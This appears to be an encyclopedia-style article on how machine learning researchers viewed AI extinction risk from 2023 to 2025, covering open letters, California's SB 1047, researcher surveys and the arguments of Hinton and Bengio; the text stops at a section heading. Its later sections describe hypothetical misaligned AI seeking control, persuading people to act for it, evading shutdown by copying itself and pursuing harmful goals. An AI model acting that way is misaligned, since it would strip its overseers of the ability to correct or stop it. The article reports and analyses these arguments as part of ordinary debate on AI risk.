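# Mainstream machine learning researchers and AI risk after ChatGPT, 2023–2025

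## The field before ChatGPT, and the letters researchers signed from 2023 to 2025

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Its research community is the people who publish at the field's main venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, and they work in both universities and companies. Three of them appear in almost every account of the dispute over AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun of New York University shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's AI. Hinton also worked for Google until May 2023, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta for most of the period from 2023 to 2025.

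Academics in the field had long avoided speculating about where it might lead. In a chapter for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Stuart Russell of Berkeley explain that over-promising had brought on several "winters" in the field, and that other computer scientists often viewed it with scepticism. Many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. That left outsiders, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to discuss the far future. Their main worry is that people specify objectives badly, so a very capable system might pursue the wrong one. Getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend is known as the alignment problem. The worst outcomes would be human extinction and loss of control, when people can no longer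 correct or stop such a system. Research on present harms such as discrimination, usually called AI ethics, found somewhat more support among academics.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, as Murray (2023) reported for the University of California. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Several companies had said they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and many researchers now thought they might live to see it.

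### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. All other signatories first saw the text when the institute invited them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

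The letter called on all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue. There was no settled measure of "more powerful", so the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check.

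The grounds were much broader than the demand. The authors described an "out-of-control race" among labs whose systems not even their makers could understand. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. A researcher who feared propaganda and thought the talk of nonhuman minds absurd could sign in good conscience, and so could one with the opposite priorities. (AI ethics researchers, some of whose own work the letter cites, objected that it drew attention away from present harms.)

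Bengio and Russell are the first two names on the list. They are followed by Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI; Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward; John Hopfield, who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton; Conitzer; Moshe Vardi of Rice University; and three research scientists at DeepMind. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago," and gave the unexpected acceleration of the technology as his reason for changing his mind. By 5 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures. The text had leaked early, and in the first days someone maliciously added the names of people who had never signed.

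A signature verified by an organiser shows that a person is willing to support a text publicly, but a missing signature shows much less. Neither Hinton nor LeCun signed the letter, for different reasons. LeCun rejected its premise, while Hinton later explained that he had not wanted to criticise Google publicly before leaving the company.

In April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI answered with their own letter, which offered "a balanced perspective". It began with the benefits of AI, from protein structures to cancer screening, and then listed concerns about errors, biased recommendations, privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs. It did not mention extinction or loss of control, or call for a slowdown. It made requests that scientific societies often make, such as public money for research on large models, access for university researchers to corporate models, and more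 conference tracks on safety and ethics. The signatories did not split into two camps, since Selman signed both letters, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another past president of AAAI, signed its letter in April and a statement about extinction in May.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked people who had signed the pause letter what they thought. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions. Twenty-one people spoke to them directly, and others filled in questionnaires.

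Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up", which the two students took to be the consensus.

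They signed because of the effects they expected the letter to have. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would make caution somewhat easier for companies to justify. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted regulators to take notice. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. All of them thought development was moving too fast, and most of their worries concerned problems that were already visible: models that nobody can interpret, convincing falsehoods, lost jobs, and power in the hands of a few companies. Some did worry about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. The two kinds of worry overlap. Barto's complaint that "you ask for something, but not what you should have asked for" describes the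 alignment problem, and he made it in the same conversations in which he spoke of propaganda and careless engineering.

About a quarter of the emails received a reply, and the sample leans towards MIT, so its proportions cannot be assumed to hold for the whole list. Still, several senior professors signed the pause letter without supporting its central request, so the number of signatures cannot be treated as the number of researchers who feared extinction.

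### One sentence on extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which avoided most of that ambiguity by being only 22 words long. Its signatories hold that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts who took those risks seriously see how many others did too.

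The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, lists the notable signatories. They included Hinton, who had left Google that month, and Bengio. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, also signed, as did Barto, the security researcher Dawn Song, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. The list began with more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Among them were the chief executives of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun was the best-known absentee.

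The statement is a claim about priorities, with no policy, no date, and no request that anyone in particular act or that any company stop anything. It also gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with it. This is why the heads of the three labs could sign it. None of them appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which would have required their companies to halt their largest training runs. The statement is better evidence of belief than the letter, though, because a signer of a single proposition can hardly claim to have agreed with only the general sentiment. It showed that many of the field's most cited people considered extinction a serious enough possibility to say so under their own names, which very few of them had done a year earlier. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed,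 because the center published only the signers' names and nobody knows how many people declined.

Company staff had particular reasons to keep quiet about AI risks. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control and extinction, and wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing such concerns. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. Six of the thirteen withheld their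 names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Because signing could harm people in that position, a missing signature is not evidence that they were unconcerned.

### California's SB 1047

Researchers who had agreed on a one-sentence statement about extinction split publicly over SB 1047, a California bill that set out thresholds, duties and penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. It passed the State Assembly in August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

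The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to the very few models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. A company that further trained such a model became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; or something comparably grave. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

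Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write and publish a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have protected employees who took their concerns to the state, much as the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offence and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, in addition to any damages.

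On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called this "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. (Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.) They were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI, and they stressed that the bill had no licensing regime and would not require companies to get an agency's permission before training a model. A week later, in Fortune magazine, Bengio (2024) repeated the case in a courteous reply to Fei-Fei Li.

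Li, a Stanford professor who built ImageNet, the image collection used to develop modern computer vision, had attacked the bill in the same magazine. She argued that it would hold the original developer responsible for what others did with a model, although no developer can foresee every use. Companies would then stop releasing models openly, she said, which would most hurt universities and small firms, since they cannot afford to train their own. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared a general AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that safety depends on the application, so the law should regulate applications rather than models. LeCun agreed with Ng on that point and also dismissed the existential risk behind the bill as an illusion.

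Some of these objections were stronger than others against the bill as passed. Li had worried about the shutdown requirement, but the final version covered only copies the developer controlled, not those already on other people's computers. No university was training models that cost $100 million each. The worry about liability was sounder, since the developer's tests did have to account for what others might do to a model after release. Ng's objection was the most fundamental, and no amendment could have met it. If a future model can give any competent user the means to make a biological weapon, the danger exists before anyone has built an application, and the model is the place to check. But if models will not have such abilities for a long time, the checks burden developers for no benefit. The two sides' disagreement about the law rested on a disagreement about what the next models would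 be able to do.

Signing an earlier letter did not reliably predict support for SB 1047. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), although Hassabis and Altman had both signed a statement the year before calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. Anthropic gave cautious support. Some staff disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a letter supporting the bill, whose signatories included Jan Leike, formerly co-head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* repeats the sponsors' count of more than 120 supporters employed at frontier companies and over 70 academic researchers. That is considerable support for a state bill, though it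 represents a tiny part of a field whose largest conferences draw well over ten thousand people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions, which is close to Ng's objection. He added that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, which suggests a wider law than Wiener's. He agreed with the bill's supporters that the state needed to act, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and announced that he would work with Li and other researchers on what to do next. A year later he signed a lighter successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

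### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which is much shorter than the pause letter and makes a much stronger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until a broad consensus exists among scientists that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports doing so. The prohibition has no end date, unlike the six-month pause requested in the earlier letter. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that a consensus existed.

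Hinton signed this time, alongside Bengio and Russell. The Future of Life Institute also lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Even the leading signatories interpreted what they had signed differently. Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Bloomberg Law called it a ban in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

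By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures on the statement, more than four times the 31,810 on the pause letter. Most of that growth is little evidence of what machine learning researchers think, because the organisers had sought out actors, clergy, retired officers and politicians of both American parties, and anyone could add a name. But the statement's first condition, a broad scientific consensus, gives scientists' opinion a formal role that it had in none of the earlier texts. A list of volunteers cannot show whether that consensus exists, because consensus depends on the views of everyone in the field, including the many who sign nothing.

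## What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys can reach researchers who never sign public letters, though only if they respond. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest survey of 2023 in October, a few months after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. It had asked researchers nearly the same questions in 2016 and in the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the results also show how answers changed. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), gives the full account.

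### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It emailed about 20,000 of them and offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. In all, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with a working address. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, and many came in several wordings so that AI Impacts could measure how much the wording affected the answers.

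Nearly every respondent received two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. For one, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist some day and divide 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity. HLMI meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other question was directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw one of three versions. The table combines figures from the journal paper and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

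| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result of HLMI, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

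The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave higher figures than those asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be likelier. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Differences of a few percentage points between these answers therefore mean little.

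The answers cover both literal extinction and other disasters on that scale. In its *FAQ* on the survey's method, AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to each.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

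The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so ChatGPT did not make the typical researcher more afraid of extinction. The share giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although the 2022 figure rests on only 559 answers. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, as the year by which they gave it even odds of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Support for safety research had mostly grown earlier, with the share who wanted society to give it higher priority rising from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Some prominent people, including Bengio, changed their minds in 2023, but for the wider field, that year's letters look more like public statements of existing concern.

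The 70% figure is based on a broad definition of safety research. AI Impacts' examples included making models easier to interpret and policy research on sharing AI's benefits, as well as work on long-term existential risks. Support was weaker when AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question about the alignment problem, after showing them Russell's summary of it. 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

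Respondents split almost evenly on the pace of progress. AI Impacts asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to what the pause letter requested.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

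AI Impacts asked other respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecast reached even odds only in 2116, 69 years after the 2047 forecast for HLMI. The gap is strange because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. AI Impacts had also told both groups to consider only whether automation was feasible, and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

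Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about labour had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more aware of the obstacles to automation.

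The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others gave its probability at fixed dates. The first group's forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (about 2057). AI Impacts produced the combined forecast of 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

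Such framing effects, in which wording changes the answer, may also distort estimates of extinction risk. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. This reasonably answers the charge that respondents mistyped tiny numbers, but it does not show that 5% is a well-founded estimate, and AI Impacts itself tells readers to treat the forecasts as rough.

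### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London (UCL) that did not use probabilities. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited a random selection of people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their population was wider than that of AI Impacts because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

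These researchers were also optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and 9% saying that the risks were greater. The survey also included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 replies into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention that policymakers and the media give to extinction, and as a sign that researchers see AI as what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology".

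The same researcher could easily have contributed to both the UCL and AI Impacts results, although they look contradictory. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misinformation first because it is already happening. The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. Asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh. The UCL question records only each person's greatest worry, so it misses any others, however serious.

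The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the replies. "Alignment and control" was a separate category (4.0%), as were "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of replies, and probably less, because one reply could fall into as many as three categories.

About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%).

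### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey on principle. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Critics in Scientific American had argued in early 2024 that the survey was biased towards alarm. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on extreme risks from AI, paid for the survey.

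AI Impacts replies that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias. On the objection of principle, it argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future whenever they regulate a technology or leave it alone. It adds that rough guesses are enough to refute the common claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. These arguments support a modest use of the survey, which is good evidence that the worry is common among researchers but weak evidence of how large the danger is. Being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting. Grace and colleagues report that when Karger and colleagues asked 88 people with strong forecasting records how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts.

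### Who answered and who did not

A more practical problem is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Because only 15% of the researchers responded, those known to hold that view make up about 9% of everyone contacted. A fairly small difference between respondents and non-respondents would remove the majority, since the view would be a minority position among everyone contacted if fewer than 49% of non-respondents held it. For the overall share to fall below a quarter, fewer than a fifth of non-respondents would have to hold it.

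AI Impacts tried to limit response bias and check for it. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could learn more from the links to earlier surveys and the organisers' names. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. The team also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of industry researchers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented. Neither gap seems to matter much. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction, and 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

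The best check for response bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at this group separately, and their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Committed safety researchers therefore cannot have produced the headline figure by answering in large numbers. Still, some researchers may have thought little about extinction and also ignored the email because they find such questions foolish. When AI Impacts asked people who had not responded to its 2024 survey why, 12 replied and two of them mentioned disliking the consequences of this kind of research, but 12 replies are far too few to support an estimate. A large bias looks unlikely, but a difference of about nine percentage points between those who responded and those who did not would be enough to bring the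 median below 5%.

Results look quite different when survey respondents largely select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question nearly identical to the AI Impacts one to attendees at a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording, answer format and date differed slightly from those of AI Impacts, and not all the attendees were AI researchers, but few people would attribute the whole gap to these differences.

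UCL's response rate was lower than AI Impacts', though the exact figure depends on what is counted. The team sent 99,516 invitations. Recipients started 7,595 surveys (7.6%, the rate UCL reports) and completed 5,318 (5.3%). The team analysed 4,260 (4.3%), which is the basis for the 4% that AI Impacts cites for UCL. Completed surveys give a fairer comparison, and AI Impacts' rate for those was 14%. UCL did not pay respondents, and it reports no comparison between them and the people who did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in their sample and warn against reading too much into the results.

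### Other surveys

In 2025 an AAAI panel published a survey of 475 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. According to the panel's own report, 70% opposed halting AGI research until it was fully safe. The sample is much smaller than those of the other two surveys, but its respondents also wanted caution without a halt to research.

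O'Donovan and colleagues describe two further studies that compared experts with the public. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation. The Bao finding fits well with the AI Impacts survey, in which many individual researchers gave real weight to both very good and very bad futures.

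### The forecasts and later events

The AI Impacts forecasts record what researchers believed in October 2023, and some are now out of date. One task was to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports a 50% chance of AI doing this by about 2050, 27 years after the survey. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about two decades sooner.

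In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, 24 years before the date forecast in the survey. The survey's condition was stricter, because it excluded proofs that people helped to guide, and a single early success cannot refute a forecast that gave it some probability. But respondents had expected AI to need another 22 years even to prove theorems fit for the top journals, so they seriously underestimated its progress in mathematics. They answered the questions on extinction at the same time, when the typical forecast placed HLMI more than two decades away, so those answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

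Newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" after the journal version of the 2023 results had appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. That question covered only the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about progress everywhere, so the increase from 35% in 2023 does not show that support grew. Neither the 2023 AI Impacts survey nor the AAAI panel's survey had found a majority for slowing down or halting.

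## The arguments leading researchers made for and against catastrophic risk

Survey respondents could give a probability without explaining it. Most of the arguments came from a few prominent researchers, who made them in blog posts, interviews and hearings, and once in a concert hall. They disagreed about whether capable machines would pursue goals that nobody intended and whether people would notice in time to correct them.

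### Hinton and the advantage of digital copies

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75. He gave three reasons in an interview with Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*: technical work had become harder at his age, he could praise Google more credibly from outside, and employees censor themselves even when nobody tells them to. He had no quarrel with Google, which he thought had acted responsibly by holding back its chatbots until Microsoft and OpenAI forced it to release them.

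For 49 of his 50 years in the field, Hinton had believed that brains were better than the computer models he was building. He changed his mind partly because a Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and partly because digital systems can share what they learn. A trained neural network is essentially a long list of numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Engineers can load the same list onto thousands of computers, let each copy learn from different data, and merge the changes, so that every copy gains what any one has learned. People cannot share knowledge this way. A physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to pass it on, which Hinton called "a long, painful process" at a conference that month, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton illustrated the advantage of digital systems by comparing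 an ordinary doctor with one who had seen 100 million patients.

Hinton's second argument was that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the models behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person (quoted in Hamilton (2023), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). This argument is weaker than his first, because GPT-4 had also read far more than any person could. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and shares Hinton's fears, noted that Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after training on much less data (Tegmark (2023), *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*). This objection doesn't affect Hinton's point about copying, since machines that pool their experience could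 overtake people even if each one learned less efficiently.

Hinton argued that greater intelligence would be dangerous because people will let AI systems set their own subgoals to make them more useful, and because control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal. To illustrate the second point, he told Lazarus about a baby who is learning to control its mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon for her to pick up. He also argued that a system wouldn't need a body to gain control, because it could talk people into acting for it.

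Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one: a baby and its mother, whom evolution has wired to care. LeCun answered that politicians and executives routinely direct staff who are smarter than they are. But those staff are only somewhat smarter than their bosses, whereas Hinton expected the gap between people and machines to be much wider. Staff and bosses also live under the same laws and depend on the same society.

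He was reluctant to put a number on the risk. When Lazarus pressed him, he said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each a 50% probability. Under that rule, each outcome would get a third if one described three instead of two. Fortune later reported that he saw a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humans after superintelligence is developed.

In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their foundational work on neural networks. Hinton warned in his first call with reporters that such systems might get out of control. In his speech at the Nobel banquet that December, he said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and that companies driven by short-term profit would not put safety first. The prize gave him a larger audience, but the committee took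 no position on his forecasts. By August 2025 he was proposing that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he admitted that he did not know how.

### Bengio's route from goals to loss of control

Bengio set out the most explicit version of the argument in May 2023, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. It runs as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
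2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool experience and read the whole internet.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that does so.
4. If its goals did not reliably include human well-being, such a system could cause catastrophic harm.

He concluded that once researchers know how to build superintelligence, somebody could build a "potentially rogue AI". A malicious person might do so on purpose, or a company or an army might do so by accident, since competition rewards systems that act with more autonomy. For example, a system asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

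Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. Bengio himself raised the objection that harm is possible but not certain, and that researchers may learn to align such systems well. He replied that they had not yet done so, and that a large difference in power can magnify a small error in a system's goals. He drew an analogy with corporations. Society wants useful goods and services, but it tells companies to maximise profit within the law, and powerful companies find loopholes or lobby to change the law. Governments did eventually pass antitrust and pollution laws, which is somewhat reassuring, but Bengio worried that an AI system could be smarter than any corporation and would not need human employees to carry out its plans.

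The four steps establish only that a catastrophe is possible. To estimate how likely it is, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked experts to assign probabilities to four statements. The first (A) is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. Given that, somebody will deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic (B), or will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C). The last (D) is that existing defences will protect us anyway. The approximate risk, if governments change nothing, is

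P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Someone who answers 50%, 20%, 20% and 90% gets 1.8%. If the same person lowers the 90% for the defences to 50%, the result is 9%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they may not be, and no one has good data for any of the four inputs, so it is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for estimating the risk. Bengio had changed his view most on A. He had once expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but his 95% confidence interval was now 5 to 20 years.

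He also answered 22 common objections. One was that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. He replied that software is easy to copy, that a system's power might grow too fast or too quietly to notice, and that people who depended on it might resist. Another was that a superhuman AI would understand human wishes and so respect them. He replied that understanding what people want is different from doing it. He accepted that the extinction scenarios were uncertain but said this did not make them unlikely, and he argued that a plausible danger should be investigated when its details are unclear.

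Bengio's critics asked why anyone would build AI with goals when it could be a tool that only answers questions. Bengio largely agreed, and thought such a tool the safest design. But he noted that a short program can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. A safe design therefore protects people only if everyone uses it. By 2025 the leading companies were building agents as fast as they could, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restated the argument with those products in mind. It proposed a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio also proposed using it to monitor misaligned agents. He founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

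### What Bengio and Russell told the Senate

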